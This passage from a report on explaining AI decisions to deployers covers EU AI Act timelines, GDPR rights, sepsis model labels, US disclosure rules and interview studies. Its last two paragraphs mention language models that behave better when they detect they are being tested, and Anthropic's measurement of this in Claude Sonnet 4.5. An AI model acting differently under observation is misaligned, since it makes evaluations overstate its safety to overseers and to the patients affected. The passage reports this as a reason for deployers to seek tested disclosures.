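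A lender could satisfy much of this without knowing anything about the network, for instance by explaining that the score counted for half of the decision and that a loan officer made the final choice. But the applicant will probably want to know what lowered the score. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. It can do that only if it is true of the model, and the lender usually depends on the developer to provide it. An explanation can match a model's predictions and still mislead, as Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail rules did by hiding the model's use of race.

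### Which duties apply in December 2026

Developers do not yet have to give deployers the instructions described in Article 13. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems a few days earlier. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Most of the standards are still missing. The standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

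| Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 13: developers give deployers instructions for use | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 26: deployers follow the instructions, monitor and suspend | Postponed to the same dates |
| Article 86: deployers explain decisions to the people affected | In application since 2 August 2026, but perhaps with little effect yet |
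| Article 50: people learn that they are dealing with AI, and developers mark generated content | In application since 2 August 2026 |

The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027. Under the Omnibus, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Read literally, these provisions may mean that a private lender using a system it bought in 2025 owes rejected applicants nothing under Article 86 today, though a court could read them more generously.

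Those applicants may do better under the EU's older data protection law, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that giving the customer a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could instead explain how far changes in the person's data would have changed the result. A company can check such a counterfactual without examining the network's internals.

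The European Commission's finished guidance, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, is of little help in choosing a model because it covers only Article 50. InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026) records its publication in the Official Journal on 12 November 2026. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* dates draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems to May 2026. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* reports a draft questionnaire for deployers who must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. The Omnibus also calls for Commission guidelines on Articles 13 and 26 but sets no date.

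European hospitals will probably wait longest, since EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert* lists medical devices among the regulated products in the later group. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit Article 13 for some of these products if product law already gives equal protection. Article 86 covers only Annex III systems, so it gives patients no right to an explanation when a tool is high-risk only as a medical device.

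### A completed hospital label

*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*, a 2020 paper by Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University, proposed a one-page model summary, like the labels on food and medicines, that a doctor or nurse could read quickly. Its completed example describes Deep Sepsis, a model that Duke staff developed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

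| Line on the label | Content, in brief | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Name, place, version and dates | Deep Sepsis at Duke University Hospital, version 1.0 | None by itself, but an old date is a reason to ask for a new label |
| Outcome and output | Probability, from 0 to 100%, of sepsis within four hours | Adopt, if the hospital defines sepsis in the same way |
| Target population | Adults in the emergency department | Restrict to those patients |
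| Time of prediction | Every hour | Adopt, if records are up to date by the hour |
| Input data | Demographics, vital signs, laboratory results and medicines from the health record | Adopt, if the hospital records all of these |
| Training data | Duke patients in 2014 and 2015 | Test locally before adopting |
| Model type | Recurrent neural network | Hardly any |
| Validation and performance | Accuracy on groups of past patients | Adopt or reject |
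| Directions for use | A nurse reviews each high-risk patient with a physician | Adopt, if the hospital has the staff |
| Unsuitable settings | Intensive care, and patients who have already had an episode of sepsis, without further evaluation | Restrict |
| Clinical rationale | The model is not interpretable and gives no reasons for a high score | Reject, if the hospital insists on reasons |
| Generalisability | Evaluated mainly at Duke | Test locally before adopting |
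| When to stop | Staff doubt its usefulness, or the hospital's data change substantially | Switch off |

The only line about the inside of the model gives its type, and few hospitals, if any, are likely to have adopted or rejected a sepsis alert because the network was recurrent. According to the line on clinical rationale, readers will get no explanation. Duke had nevertheless been using the system since late 2018, with a nurse and a physician checking each alert.

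The performance line is the most important for adoption, but a hospital cannot simply copy the figures. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model flags 60% of patients who will develop sepsis and 10% of those who won't. If a share p of patients develop it, the share of alerts that are right is

0.6p / [0.6p + 0.1(1 − p)].

In a hospital where 20% of patients develop sepsis, 60% of the model's alerts are correct, compared with 24% in a hospital where only 5% of patients do. Nurses in the second hospital would investigate about three false alarms for every real case, even though the model is equally good at distinguishing patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. A hospital therefore needs to know how common sepsis was among the test patients and how common it is among its own.

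Local testing can show that a model performs worse than its developer reported. Hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis model from Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 stays at their own hospital. The model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they examined, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures would have given a hospital good reason not to buy the model, or to change how it was used, even if the hospital knew nothing about the model's internals.

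Sendak and colleagues' guidance on when to stop using the model is harder to act on, because staff who doubt the model may disagree about whether their doubts are serious enough. A numerical threshold would settle this more easily, such as switching the model off for review if fewer than one in five alerts is right for two months in a row. The label also lacks separate figures for different groups of patients, so a hospital could not use it to tell whether the model missed more cases among Black patients, for example.

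### The Coalition for Health AI's card and the federal rule

The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, published a model card in 2024 that fills some of these gaps. Developers complete it voluntarily. It has fields for intended uses and users, uses the developer advises against, known risks and biases, the source of the training data, and maintenance plans. It groups results under usefulness and efficacy, fairness, and safety and reliability, and the developer describes the test and data behind each result. This is more useful than an accuracy figure alone because a hospital can see whether the test patients resembled its own.

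A 2024 rule from the US health department, known as HTI-1, requires companies that sell certified health records software to describe each predictive tool they supply as part of it. Since January 2025, they have had to provide 31 pieces of information about each tool, called source attributes, in plain language. These include the tool's purpose, the uses its developer warns against, its input features, its tests for accuracy and fairness, and the schedule for updating it.

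The rule requires companies to disclose how a tool performs but does not set a minimum level of performance. For some items, including tests on data from outside organisations, a company can state that the information isn't available. That statement can still be useful, because a hospital that reads it knows to run its own test. The rule also does not require a developer who sells a tool separately from certified software to supply the list.

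In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the source-attribute requirement as part of a broader deregulation programme known as HTI-5. The requirement was still in force at the start of 2026, with the proposal pending. If it is removed, hospitals could still demand the same information in their contracts, but small hospitals would have less bargaining power than large ones.

Small hospitals may also be the least able to test a tool themselves. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that about 65% of 2,425 American hospitals surveyed used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy with their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Many hospitals were therefore relying on what the developer told them. The survey did not measure whether better documents would have changed which models hospitals bought.

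### What deployers and clinicians ask for

These documents seem to require the right information. The required information includes test results, and interviews suggest that deployers want those before an explanation of how a network works inside.

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people about how organisations used explanations. The main users were machine learning engineers, who used them to find faults in their own models. Organisations also used explanations to monitor models and prepare for audits, but explanations seldom reached the people whom the models affected. Most of the explanations were scores for the importance of each input feature. Bhatt and colleagues did not compare the repairs made by engineers who had explanations with those made by engineers who had none.

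Carrie Cai and colleagues at Google interviewed 21 pathologists in 2019 about an AI assistant for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know its general strengths and weaknesses and what its developers had designed it to do, as well as its reasons in a particular case. They also wanted to know whether it was stricter or more lenient than they were in borderline cases. A developer could test this by having the assistant and a panel of pathologists grade the same slides.

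In 2022 Katharine Henry and colleagues described interviews with 20 clinicians who had used a sepsis alert system. Experience with the system, evidence of its validation and endorsement by experts helped the clinicians trust it. The interviews do not show that this trust was well placed, but they fit the experiments on written guidance, in which people gained most from facts about a model that they could not have worked out from the case in front of them.

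Interviews are a weak guide here because people tend to ask for what they know exists, and no hospital in these studies could have asked for a reliable description of a model's internal state. A clinician who has only seen feature scores might reasonably prefer a table of error rates, but might change their mind if a better kind of explanation became available.

### Why test results may not be enough

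The best argument for also wanting information about a model's internals comes from a hospital model that was never used on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a 1990s project that trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate, but another system, trained on the same data to produce if-then rules, produced a rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk.

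Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average. Doctors knew that pneumonia was especially dangerous for them and often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that made these patients appear low-risk. The researchers chose a less accurate but more readable model over the neural network because the network had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned other harmful ones that nobody had noticed.

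An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this fault, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care, so the network's predictions about them were correct. A deployer could have found the problem by adding asthma to a patient's record and watching the predicted risk fall, but only if someone had thought to check asthma. A doctor noticed it by reading the written rule, without having to suspect it first. When Caruana and colleagues later examined the data with a readable model, they found that a history of heart disease and of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason.

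Here a sentence about what a model had learned changed a deployment decision, as Andreas's test requires, but the sentence described a different model. The researchers inferred that the network had the same fault. A faithful description of the network itself would have made that inference unnecessary. If they had been confident that the description was complete, they could also have made a narrower decision, such as removing the asthma effect and keeping the more accurate model.

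Deployers have another reason to ask about a model's internals if the model can detect that it is being tested. A hospital might also adopt a language model to draft letters or answer patients' questions, and if that model behaves better during tests, its results could overstate how well it behaves on the wards. A sepsis model does not raise this problem because it cannot distinguish test patients from real ones.

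The developer could tell the hospital how often the model misbehaved when researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested, as Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is again a tested statement about behaviour. The developer needs access to the model's internals to produce it, but the hospital can use it without reading the model's activations. Article 13 may already require this information, because developers will have to describe known circumstances that could affect a system's expected accuracy or robustness. The Model Facts label and the federal list have no entry for it, so a hospital that wants it would have to ask the developer.
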